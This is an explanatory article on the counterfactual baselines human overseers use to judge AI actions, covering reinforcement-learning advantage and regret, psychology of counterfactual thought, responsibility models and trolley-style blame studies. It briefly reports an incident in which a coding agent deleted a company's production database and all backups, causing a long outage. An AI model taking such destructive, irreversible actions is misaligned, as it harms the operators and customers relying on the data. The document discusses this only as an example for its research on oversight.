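# What human overseers compare an AI's action with when they judge it

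## Judging an action against what could have been done instead

An overseer is anyone who judges what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, whether a paid rater, a trainer, an ordinary user, a regulator or a juror. Overseers may rate a chatbot's answer, approve an agent's next step or investigate a crash. To call an action good, careless or blameworthy, they usually compare it with something that did not happen, called the counterfactual baseline, or baseline. This could be what a person would have done, what the system normally does, the best it could have managed, or its not acting at all. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree about which baseline people use, and the choice of baseline can turn praise into blame.

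Take an invented case. A company has an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, move its customer database to a new server. The records arrive intact, but customers lose access for an afternoon and someone has to repair a batch of old invoices by hand. The head of engineering scores the result by how well it leaves the company, and gives it 70 out of 100. Had nobody touched the database, the company would have limped along on the old server, which is worth 40. A competent engineer's work would have been worth 60. The agent's usual work on such jobs is worth 75, and the best it could have done is worth 90. The rule for turning these numbers into a judgment is a subtraction:

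verdict = value of the action − value of the baseline

| Baseline | What the overseer compares the action with | Value | Verdict on the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | What would have happened had the AI not acted or not been there | 40 | +30 |
| Human | What a person (average, competent or the overseer) would have done in its place | 60 | +10 |
| Own-conduct | What this system usually does, or what the overseer expected of it | 75 | −5 |
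| Best-available | The best action the system could have taken, as far as the overseer can tell | 90 | −20 |

The overseers in this example agree on the facts, but one who thinks of the old server sees an achievement, while one who remembers the agent's last ten migrations sees slightly poor work.

The choice of baseline matters most when the result is middling. It matters little for an incident in April 2026, in which a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Leaving the database alone would have been better, and so would almost anything an engineer might have done, so all four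 comparisons give a negative verdict.

### What the numbers measure

"Value" means how well things should be expected to go from the action onwards. The term has an exact definition in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines value as the reward an agent can expect to collect in future, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

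Suppose the agent skipped the backup before moving the database, and the move succeeded. The outcome is still worth 70. But if one such move in five wipes out the records, leaving the company with 0, the expected value of skipping the backup was only 0.8 × 70 = 56. Compared with the engineer's 60, the agent scores +10 if judged on the outcome and −4 if judged on the decision. Two overseers can therefore use the same baseline and still disagree, because one is judging the outcome and the other the decision. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that people can do either, and that training or the design of the rating screen can influence which they do. Their example is a lottery ticket that happens to win.

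Two technical terms are the database subtraction under other names. Advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. MacGlashan and colleagues write it as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and carrying on as usual afterwards, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. The agent's advantage in the database case is −5. Regret is how far an action falls short of the best one available. Knox and colleagues write it as

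regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

where the stars mean that the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. The agent's regret is 20, which is the best-available verdict with its sign reversed.

An action that leaves a mess only an excellent agent could clean up has a higher value under Q\* than under Q, because Q assumes that the agent will keep acting as it usually does. The two measures can therefore differ in the value they give the action as well as in the baseline. In the invented case, the job ends when the database is in place, so nothing follows the action and its value is the same under both.

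### Other actions and other agents

The baselines also differ in whether the overseer imagines a different action or a different agent. *Wins above replacement* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with Dr Smith, whose treatment gives a patient severe side effects. An overseer might ask whether Dr Smith had a better treatment available. This is an action-centred contrast, which compares the action taken with others the same agent could have taken. Or the overseer might ask what other doctors would have prescribed. This is a person-centred contrast, which compares what the agent did with what another agent would have done in its place. If a better treatment existed but every other doctor would have made the same choice, Dr Smith looks blameworthy on the action-centred contrast but not on the person-centred one.

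The law uses both action-centred and person-centred comparisons. Under the action-centred "but-for" test, a defendant's act is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Negligence is person-centred because it depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. Gerstenberg and colleagues take their title from a person-centred baseball statistic, the number of wins a player adds compared with the substitute the team would otherwise have fielded.

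In the database case, the human baseline is clearly person-centred and the best-available baseline is clearly action-centred. The absence baseline is action-centred if the overseer imagines the agent declining the job. If the overseer instead imagines that the company never bought the agent, there is no agent whose options can be compared. The own-conduct baseline is action-centred as long as the overseer knows the agent's record. An overseer new to the system has no record to use and must base expectations on other systems or on people, which brings the comparison closer to the person-centred kind.

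Gerstenberg and colleagues base their model on expectations of this sort. They define an agent's responsibility as the outcome an observer expects from it in future after seeing it act, minus the outcome the observer expected before. This calculation has the same form as the verdict formula, but it measures what the observer learns about the agent from the action. An agent that succeeds by luck may get little credit in this model if its action mainly shows that it takes foolish risks.

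Which alternative an overseer thinks of is a question for psychology. When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they tend to undo abnormal events before normal ones, according to the entry on counterfactual thinking in the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science. By definition, though, the alternative must be something the agent could have done. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, note that people should not be held responsible for failing to do the impossible, even if the impossible act would have changed the outcome. So the 90 in the database case counts only if the agent really had that option. The overseer may be wrong about this, because the best-available baseline depends directly on a capability belief, which is what the overseer thinks the system can do, whether or not that is true.

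### One crash and two human drivers

Overseers who agree to compare an AI with a person can still reach different verdicts. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph, so the car did better by that comparison.

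Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejected the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argued that a careful and competent driver adjusts to a scene's risks before any child comes into view, and that double-parked cars at school drop-off time are a plain warning. He said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would have avoided the panic stop altogether, or might have taken another route. *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes newsletter essay that discusses the crash, treats Koopman's driver as a stronger standard than the merely attentive driver.

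Waymo and Koopman both compare the car with a human driver, but they disagree about when that imagined driver takes over. Waymo's driver takes over as the child appears, at whatever speed the car was already going, so the comparison leaves out the car's earlier choices. Koopman's driver is driving for the whole approach. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, sets out to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, which leaves room for considering the whole approach.

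The facts alone do not settle which comparison is right. The federal crash investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), reports that the car was going 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The car was under the limit, but a cautious driver might have gone slower. The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published that account in March.

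The database case has the same gap. An engineer who takes over as the copying starts may score 60. One who planned the job from the beginning might have scheduled it for the night, when no customer would notice, and scored 80. Human overseers would therefore judge the agent at +10 against the first engineer and −10 against the second.

### The same action a year later

Suppose the overseer judges the same migration again a year later. After watching the agent, and others like it, handle many more migrations, the overseer now thinks its usual work is worth 85 and its best 95. The result is still worth 70, so the verdict falls from −5 to −15 on the own-conduct baseline and from −20 to −25 on the best-available baseline. The absence and human verdicts stay at +30 and +10, because the old server and the engineer have not changed.

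People may judge the same behaviour more harshly as they come to expect more from AI. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports this shift in standards among people voting on answers from chatbots whose versions had not changed. Under the subtraction rule, whether rising expectations lead to harsher judgments depends on the baseline. An overseer who holds the agent to an engineer's standard has no reason to become harsher until engineers improve.

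How much the overseer's expectation matters also depends on the kind of verdict. In an absolute verdict, the overseer judges whether something is good enough against a standard held in mind, while in a relative verdict, the overseer judges which of two things seen together is better. Suppose the overseer sees the first migration, worth 70, beside a second worth 65. Against an expectation of 75, the first scores −5 and the second −10. Against an expectation of 85, they score −15 and −20. The higher expectation lowers both scores, but the first job is still five points ahead, so an overseer who only has to pick the better job can ignore the expectation.

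That reasoning holds only if the overseer compares both jobs with the same baseline. If a cheaper agent whose usual work is worth 55 did the second job, its result of 65 scores +10 against the own-conduct baseline, while the better job scores −5. An overseer who praises agents for beating expectations can then end up praising the worse result.

### Where the verdicts go

Some human judgments are used to train the AI. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog by moving a slider between punishment and praise after every step. Knox and colleagues work with a method in which people choose between two short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm infers from many such choices what it should reward. In both cases, the developer has to make an assumption about what the overseer was comparing. If a trainer gives a score of −5 to mean "below your usual standard" but the algorithm treats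 it as "a bad thing to do", the agent learns to avoid a decent action.

Ratings of finished products carry a similar risk. Chen and colleagues point out that providers monitor these ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, and that buyers choose models from public leaderboards built on human votes. Both groups take a falling score as evidence of a change in the system, but if raters use the own-conduct or best-available baseline, it may reflect a change in the raters instead.

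An overseer who approves an action in advance can only forecast its value, and the obvious alternative is that the agent does not take the step. It is doubtful how much overseers compare the two. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and Anthropic suggests that reviewing can become a habit. Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, which is consistent with comparing the agent's actions with its normal conduct.

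Incident reviews and courts come after the harm, and they separate whether the AI caused it from whether the AI fell below a standard, two questions that a single score combines. Laypeople seem to separate them too. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause than the human involved (73 against 60 on average) but blamed the two about equally (65 and 62), though the gaps varied a good deal with the scenario. Evidence of this sort comes mostly from members of the public, who have no case file, no professional standard to apply and no one checking their reasons, so applying it to crash investigators or judges is an extrapolation.

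### Four views of what overseers do

Researchers have offered different accounts of the comparison people actually make. The replacement idea of Gerstenberg and colleagues suggests that overseers compare the AI with a person in its place, if people extend the idea from humans to machines. MacGlashan and colleagues propose modeling the feedback people give while training an agent as advantage, which compares an action with what the agent usually does. Knox and colleagues model people's preferences by regret, which compares the agent's action with the best one available.

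The remaining view is that overseers judge an AI by what it did, without comparing it to an alternative. This view draws on *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, in which Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people simulated car journeys where a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The researchers had expected participants to use an absence baseline, holding the AI responsible to the extent that the pair would have arrived on time without its help. But a simpler model, based only on how much the AI had actually contributed to the outcome, captured the participants' judgments about the AI.

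## How people come up with the alternative

Three of those four views require an overseer to imagine something that did not happen, and the possibilities are endless. The agent that moved the database could have checked the invoices first, waited until midnight or asked an engineer for help. The company could have chosen a different server, or even a different line of business. People don't work through all these possibilities. They think of one or two almost at once, and different people tend to think of the same ones, according to *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the psychological research.

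### From an event to its normal version

Much of this research goes back to a story that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1982. Mr Jones leaves the office at his usual time but drives home by an unusual route. A truck hits his car at an intersection and kills him. When people imagine how he might have lived, most imagine him taking his usual route. In a second version he takes the usual route but leaves earlier than usual, and most people change the time he left. Nobody changes the least likely part of the story, the two vehicles reaching the same spot at the same moment.

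Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people work out what might have been by changing a past event and replaying it in their heads, a shortcut they named the simulation heuristic. According to OECS, they distinguished three kinds of change. A "downhill" change, such as putting Mr Jones back on his usual route, removes something unlikely. An "uphill" change adds something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change swaps one detail for another that is equally likely. People prefer downhill changes, probably because these are the easiest to imagine.

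Norm theory, which Kahneman published with Dale Miller in 1986, explains where the alternative comes from. An unusual event reminds people of its normal version, and they compare the event with that, so an overseer doesn't need to choose a baseline beforehand. If the database agent made a backup before each of its last ten jobs but skips it this time, the omission reminds the overseer of the usual backup. Two overseers who read the same log can have different baselines because they remember different things.

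According to Byrne, the person then keeps both the real and the altered version of events in mind and compares them. Working memory is limited, so people consider only a few altered versions. In the review, Byrne identifies several features of a story that people are especially likely to change, and describes experiments in which each tendency disappears.

| People tend to undo | Example | What they imagine | When the tendency disappears |
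|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual events | Mr Jones takes an unusual route and dies in a crash | He takes his usual route | A different unusual choice would have turned out better, as when a gambler who normally bets a medium amount bets a small one and a large bet would have paid off |
| Events within someone's control | Steven stops at a bar, gets stuck in traffic and arrives too late to save his dying wife | He skips the bar | People attempt a task themselves, or watch someone attempt it, instead of reading about it |
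| Actions | Lisa switches her shares to another company and loses $1,000, while Jenny keeps hers and loses the same | Lisa keeps her old shares | People look back over a long period and do not know how the missed opportunity would have turned out |
| The latest event | Two players win if their coins match; Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails | Laura tosses heads | The story has already suggested a different result for the first toss |

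Moral norms also affect which alternatives people imagine. People seldom wish away an action that duty called for. If Steven is late because he visited his elderly parents, they seldom wish that he had not gone, although skipping the visit would have saved as much time as skipping the bar. When an action breaks a norm, people ask both whether the person could have done something else and whether the person should have. In Byrne's example, a doctor's patient dies of an allergic reaction to a drug. People blame the doctor if another drug was available, and also if the doctor should have checked the patient's records for allergies. If people judge machines the same way, they may seldom wish that an AI agent had acted differently when it followed the company's written procedure and the result was bad.

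Psychologists disagree about why people choose these features. One explanation is that people change whatever was most likely to have gone differently and to have changed the result. In one experiment, a game-show contestant picked the wrong door, and people held him more responsible if he had wavered over the right one and knew enough to answer the question behind it. Byrne prefers the explanation that people change whatever already has an alternative attached. Lisa's old shares are part of her story, so people can easily imagine her keeping them, whereas nothing in Jenny's story suggests a second possibility. The exceptions in the table favour Byrne's explanation, because each tendency goes away once the story supplies a different alternative. The crash favours it too, because the likelihood explanation suggests that people should undo the extraordinary coincidence of the two vehicles meeting,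 and they tend not to.

The alternative that comes to mind does not always determine whom people blame. When the driver who hits Mr Jones is drunk, people still think "if only he had taken his usual route", but they name the drunk driver as the cause. Byrne explains that people look for causes among the things that strongly produce an outcome, but when they think "if only", they consider anything that would have prevented it. So an overseer who says that the database move should have waited until night may blame whoever wrote the faulty migration script, rather than the agent for starting in the afternoon.

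Most of these experiments use readers, which is another reason for caution. People who fail to solve a sum under time pressure wish they had had more time or a pen, which were outside their control, while people who read about the same failure wish the person had picked the easier sum. Byrne reports that people who watch the attempt respond like the person making it. OECS also describes this difference as a problem for research based on written stories. Someone who supervises an agent live may therefore be more likely to blame the tools or the deadline than someone who reads the incident report the next day. But professionals do not always focus on outside causes. In reports of near misses, airline pilots wrote about their own errors, such as misunderstanding a controller's words.

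### What people treat as possible

People never consider some alternatives that would have worked. Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied this in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* by giving participants short stories about someone with a problem. In one, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants had to say whether it was possible for Josh to hail a taxi, sneak onto public transport, sell his car for a ride or teleport. The researchers used 144 such options, and half the participants had a second and a half to answer each one.

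In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips (2017) found that participants in a hurry said immoral or irrational options were impossible almost 40% of the time, while those with time to think rarely did. Time pressure made no real difference to ordinary options such as taking a taxi. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect for immoral actions in a preregistered study, *The moral landscape of war*.

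These hasty answers matter because more considered judgments seem to depend on them. Phillips (2017) reports that when people decide whether someone was forced to act, their verdicts follow what they judge possible when they answer quickly, rather than after reflection. An overseer may likewise not consider options that were open to an AI but improper. The database agent could perhaps have kept customers online by copying their records to an unapproved server, but few overseers would fault it for not doing so.

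What people think is right also affects what they regard as normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. One group estimated the average, another the ideal and a third the normal amount. The first group put the average for television at four hours, while the third put the normal amount at about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal.

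If people treat an AI's conduct the same way, the own-conduct baseline will be less statistical than it looks. An overseer who thinks of what the database agent "normally" does may have 80 in mind, which is between its usual 75 and its best 90, and would then score the migration at −10 instead of −5.

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) tested how people combine the two ingredients in *What Comes to Mind?*. They invented a hobby, "flubbing", so that their 400 participants would have no opinions about it. Each participant was shown 100 people, one at a time, with the number of minutes each had flubbed in the past week and a health grade for that amount, from A+ to D−. Half the participants learned that flubbing was healthy and the other half that more than a few minutes was dangerous. The researchers also varied whether the amounts clustered around one value or two. Then, without warning,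 they asked participants for the first number of minutes that came to mind.

The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes among participants who thought flubbing was healthy and 34 among those who thought it was dangerous. Their estimates of the average amount were much closer together, at 49 and 41. Participants had a fair idea of what was common, but the first number they thought of was shifted towards what they considered good.

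The researchers then compared formulas for predicting these first numbers. One added how common an amount was to how good it was, and another multiplied them:

chance of coming to mind ∝ how common × how good

Multiplying fitted the answers far better than the adding formula, even though it had two fewer adjustable parameters. This matters for options that are excellent but rare. Suppose an overseer knows three ways to move a database (the numbers are invented, and adding gives both ingredients equal weight).

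| Method | How common | How good | Chance of coming to mind, multiplying | Chance of coming to mind, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without a backup | 0.55 | 0.2 | 21% | 24% |
| Back up, then copy | 0.40 | 0.9 | 69% | 42% |
| Run both servers side by side for a week | 0.05 | 1.0 | 10% | 34% |

If an option's chance of coming to mind depends on how common it is multiplied by how good it is, the best method comes to mind one time in ten, because hardly anyone uses it. An overseer who thinks this way will usually compare the agent's action with good, familiar practice. They will use the best-available baseline only when the best option is also common or when someone points it out.

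The participants in the flubbing experiment were naming a quantity, not judging anybody, so its relevance to blame depends on whether people find alternative actions in the same way. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, argue that they do. From research on planning, causal reasoning and moral judgment, they conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. As OECS describes their account, a person first divides the possible outcomes into kinds, then draws a few of them with odds that depend on probability and value, and reasons only about those. How people make the initial division is an open question, although brain studies suggest that memories of past events supply much of the material.

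### Working out how the alternative would have ended

Once people have an alternative in mind, they still have to judge whether it would have changed the outcome. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues propose that people do this by mental simulation, and their counterfactual simulation model was first worked out for colliding balls. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, explain the idea. Ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, an observer imagines the scene without A, lets B roll on and checks whether it still goes through. The observer cannot be certain of B's path, so the answer is a probability:

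strength of the cause = p(outcome without A ≠ actual outcome)

The observer sees A as the cause if B would have missed the gate in nine out of ten imagined runs, but A made no difference if B was heading for the gate anyway.

Gerstenberg's team tracked people's eyes to look for direct evidence of these simulations, in a study that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in 2017. Participants watched 18 clips of two billiard balls colliding, some of which ended with a ball going through a gate. The researchers told some participants beforehand that they would have to rate statements such as "Ball A caused ball B to go through the gate." These participants looked along the path that B would have taken if A had not been there, most often when it was hard to tell whether A had mattered. Participants who had to report only what happened did not look along that path.

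The eye movements are good evidence that people simulate alternatives while they watch, even when nobody tells them to. They also show that people do not do this every time they see something happen; the causal question prompted it. A reviewer who has to say whether an AI agent caused an outage would probably think about what would have happened otherwise, but one who only has to record whether the agent finished its task might never do so.

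Removing a ball from the scene is an absence baseline. Wu and colleagues apply the same method to agents with intentions. In their animations, a red character tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue character can help or hinder by moving boxes. Their model imagines red's journey many times without blue, with some randomness in red's choices, and counts how often the result changes. It combines this with an estimate of what blue was trying to do:

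responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

Here α is a starting level, and the two β terms are weights that the researchers fitted to participants' answers. In two scenarios, blue seemed equally keen to help and red reached the star, but participants gave blue more responsibility in the one where red would have failed alone. When blue tried to block red and red succeeded anyway, participants gave blue little responsibility for red's success. Across three experiments, intention and counterfactual together explained responsibility judgments best.

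It is less clear whether overseers treat an AI like the blue character. An absence baseline wasn't needed to explain how people judged the AI in the shared-driving experiment, and in Gerstenberg's replacement model the observer imagines another agent in place of the one removed. An observer's simulation is also only as good as their understanding of the system. Few people could say what a database agent would have done with one more instruction, though most can predict how a billiard ball will roll.

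### Suggested alternatives and missing knowledge

If blame depends on the alternative people have in mind, changing the alternative should change the blame. Byrne describes an experiment in which people heard a lawyer suggest how an attack might have gone differently. When the lawyer described something the victim could have done to prevent the attack, people blamed the victim more and the attacker less. When the lawyer described a change in the victim's behaviour that would have made no difference, they shifted blame towards the attacker.

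Kovacevic, Kominsky and colleagues, in *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents*, produced part of this effect by asking people to complete a sentence. Their 346 participants read about someone who harmed another person after skipping a difficult check. Some then completed a sentence in which the wrongdoer made the check ("If only Ian ran to the bus so he could ask that woman..."). Others completed one in which the victim had been more careful. Participants who completed the sentence about the victim held the wrongdoer less responsible. They did not hold the victim clearly more responsible, so the prompt did not simply shift blame from the wrongdoer to the victim.

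An earlier experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips, summarised by Kovacevic and colleagues, is closer to the situation of an AI and its operator. Participants considered how a bad outcome could have been avoided, either by a person acting differently or by a machine working better. Those who thought about the machine saw the person as less of a cause. The wording of an incident form could have a similar effect after an accident with an AI system. Whoever writes the form can influence which alternative people consider by asking either "What should the operator have done?" or "What should the system have done?"

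People also look for different alternatives when an agent did not know what it was doing. In another experiment, Kovacevic and colleagues asked 300 people to complete "If only..." after reading a story, and analysed the answers of 284. In one of the stories, Rose parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities, and a man who needs it misses his weekly therapy. What participants thought of first depended on what the wrongdoer in their story knew:

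- When the wrongdoer knew the facts, as when Rose had seen that the space was reserved, 81% thought first of a different action, such as parking elsewhere.
- When finding out was easy, as when Rose needed only to read a sign, 86% thought first of the wrongdoer finding out.
- When finding out was hard, as when Rose would have had to wait for an attendant to return from lunch, the answers varied more. The most common, at 37%, was a different action.
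- When there was no way to know, as when someone had moved the sign, the most common first thought, at 46%, was that the information should have been available.

Participants held a wrongdoer who skipped an easy check just as responsible as one who knew the facts. They were more lenient when the check was hard, and most lenient when the wrongdoer could not have known. The alternative that participants thought of first explained part of this pattern. Ignorance therefore excuses a wrongdoer partly because it keeps people from thinking "she should have acted differently", and it no longer excuses her when they think "she should have checked" instead.

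A warning can also remove an alternative. In experiments that Gilbert and three co-authors published in 2015, Josh lends his car to Sarah, who has a serious accident. Participants saw Josh as more of a cause if he had known that the brakes were faulty. If he had also warned Sarah, they rated him almost as low as if he had known nothing, because they could no longer think "if only he had told her".

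For AI agents, the equivalent of Josh's knowledge is often recorded in a log. An investigator who finds that an agent had read a note about unreliable backups can easily see what it should have done instead. If there was no note, the investigator may think of whoever should have written one. An agent that reports a risk before going ahead might be treated with some of the leniency that Josh was. But the wrongdoers in these stories were people, and overseers may expect a machine to check everything.

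### Whether machines have a different right answer

If moral norms help determine which alternatives people consider, people who hold machines to different norms than humans should blame them for different things. The main evidence comes from versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person, who will die instead. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments in which 316 participants judged a human or a robot in this position. Participants expected the robot to sacrifice one person for four more strongly than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

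In three further studies, Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found a sharper difference. In the same dilemma, people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, and the reverse for humans. The research on default possibilities may explain why. Diverting the vehicle kills someone, which is wrong for a person to do, so it hardly occurs to people that a human bystander should have done it. But if they think of a robot as a device for producing good results, diverting the vehicle is the first alternative they consider.

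That picture of robots has some support. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But people also care about whom a machine saves, not only how many. In the experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which had 3,752 participants in all, a robot had to choose whom to rescue after an accident and could not avoid choosing by doing nothing. People rated it more highly for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference.

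Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, did not find the difference that Malle's group had reported. In their first experiment, 195 undergraduates read about a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" that either diverted a trolley or let it run on, and rated the blame on a 100-point scale. They blamed the human equally for acting (31) and for doing nothing (32). They blamed the AI more in both cases, and blamed it slightly more for acting (46) than for doing nothing (42), the opposite of what Malle's results would predict. In a second experiment, with 194 students, the agent had to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Students blamed both the human and the AI more for pushing than for standing by.

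A third experiment, in which 236 students judged both dilemmas, contradicts Malle's finding less than the headline result suggests. In the trolley dilemma, the students' average blame for the human was 48 for acting and 34 for doing nothing, while for the AI it was 44 either way. This resembles the 2015 pattern, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as people blaming robots almost as much for refraining as for acting. The difference between human and AI was not statistically significant, but with only about 59 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this kind. The first experiment is stronger evidence against Malle's finding because its averages do not even point in the same direction as that finding.

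The studies also differ in the machine being judged, which was a robot in Malle's and a computer program in Zhang's. A robot standing beside a switch may seem more like someone who ought to act. The safest reading is that people sometimes expect a machine to make a sacrifice they would not ask of a person, but that this expectation is not reliable enough to assume in a new setting. Trolley dilemmas are also very different from an overseer's ordinary work, which seldom involves deciding whether an AI should have killed someone.

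Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may also have judged the AI more harshly in their first experiment because they dislike machines making life-and-death decisions at all. For someone with that objection, the right alternative would have been to leave the decision to a person. The story did not offer that option, and the students gave only ratings, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many of them had it in mind.

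## The view that overseers compare the AI with a person

Someone who thinks that no machine should decide who dies has a person in mind as the alternative. According to the view that overseers use a human baseline, they make the same comparison in ordinary cases, imagining a person in the AI's place and asking whether that person would have done better.

There are good reasons to expect overseers to compare an AI with a person. Until recently, people did most of the work that AI does now, so an AI that moves a database or drives a taxi is likely to remind an overseer of a person doing the same job. Most overseers also know much more about what an engineer or a driver can do than about what an AI system can do. And the comparison is useful, because a company unhappy with its AI agent can often give the job back to a person. But the most detailed theory of this kind is about people judging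 other people, so the case for this view depends a good deal on how well the theory applies to judgments of machines.

### Blame as a change in what the observer expects

In the replacement model of Gerstenberg and colleagues, the observer doesn't know at first what sort of agent this is, but has a rough idea of how common each sort is. The model uses three:

- A reasonable agent usually picks the option with the better odds.
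- An unreasonable agent usually picks the option with the worse odds, out of confusion or foolishness.
- A skilled agent can tell how things will turn out and picks accordingly.

When the agent acts, the observer revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type)

The revised beliefs give a new estimate of how often the agent is likely to succeed in future. The agent gets credit if the estimate rises and blame if it falls.

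The researchers tested the model on 83 people recruited online. About half judged goalkeepers facing penalty kicks, and the rest judged game-show contestants guessing which of two colours a spinner would land on. Every player knew the odds, for example that a striker shoots to the right 80% of the time. Participants saw what each player chose and whether it worked, then rated the player's blame or credit from 0 to 100. The games are mathematically identical, but a good goalkeeper might be able to predict a shot from the striker's run-up, whereas no skill helps a contestant predict the spinner.

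The table applies the model to odds of 80 to 20. The starting beliefs are those the researchers used for their own predictions: 50% reasonable, 5% unreasonable and 45% skilled for goalkeepers, and 50% reasonable, 25% unreasonable and 25% skilled for contestants. In this simplified version, a reasonable agent always follows the odds and succeeds 80% of the time, an unreasonable agent succeeds 20% of the time, and a skilled agent never fails.

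| What the observer sees | Goalkeeper's expected success (0.86 at the start) | Contestant's expected success (0.70 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely choice, succeeds | 0.89 (+0.03) | 0.87 (+0.17) |
| Unlikely choice, succeeds | 0.92 (+0.06) | 0.60 (−0.10) |
| Likely choice, fails | 0.80 (−0.06) | 0.80 (+0.10) |
| Unlikely choice, fails | 0.20 (−0.66) | 0.20 (−0.50) |

A goalkeeper who dives the unlikely way and saves the ball is probably skilled. A contestant who bets on the unlikely colour and wins is as likely to be a fool as a clairvoyant. (The researchers rescaled the model's output to match the ratings, so a small plus after a failure means little blame, not praise.)

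Participants' ratings showed this pattern. In both games, they blamed a player more for failing at an attempt that was unlikely to succeed than at one that was likely to. But they gave goalkeepers more credit for an unlikely success than for a likely one, and gave contestants less. The researchers had told participants that the goalkeepers could not anticipate the shot, but many participants apparently did not believe this.

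The averages for each game combine participants who gave more credit for unlikely successes with participants who gave less. Those who gave more outnumbered the others by about four to one among people judging goalkeepers, while the two groups were about equal among people judging contestants. If the database agent tries a strange method instead of the usual one and the records arrive intact, two overseers reading the same log may disagree about whether it acted well. One may credit the agent with knowing something the engineers didn't, and the other may fault it for taking a stupid risk that happened to work.

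The model's good fit to the ratings is not strong support on its own, since Gerstenberg and colleagues picked starting beliefs that suited the ratings. Two other facts support the model more strongly. First, it cannot produce less blame for failing on a long shot, whatever the starting beliefs, so the blame ratings could have refuted it. Second, Samuel Johnson and Lance Rips's rival theory, that people give more credit for choosing the best available option, can't explain why goalkeepers earned extra credit for choosing the worse one.

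Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues addressed the problem of starting beliefs in a follow-up experiment in *Lucky or clever?*. They told 82 new participants that some players were average, some skilled and some unskilled, and asked them to estimate which type each player was. After an unlikely success, participants thought it 62% likely that a goalkeeper was skilled, compared with 51% for a contestant. Participants gave credit for a surprising success if they took it as a sign of skill, but not if they doubted the player's skill. Merely mentioning skilled contestants also changed the ratings. Participants no longer gave contestants clearly less credit for unlikely wins, which they had done in the first experiment.

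With an AI, an overseer may be able to test what sort of agent it is instead of guessing. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a self-driving car that enters an intersection without the right of way because another car is signalling a turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. A reasonable car might do this, as human drivers often do, but so might a pathological one. Both could give the same explanation, that going ahead was unlikely to cause a crash. The researchers therefore ask what the car would have done in other circumstances, such as whether it would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. A car whose only goal was to get across would have had no reason to wait. Nobody can put a person through the same situation twice, but an investigator with access to the car's software can test how it would have acted.

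### Where the model stops being about other people

The 2018 work also added a second ingredient, which makes the theory less purely about replacing one agent with another. In its last version, the formula is

responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected success) + w₂ × (pivotality)

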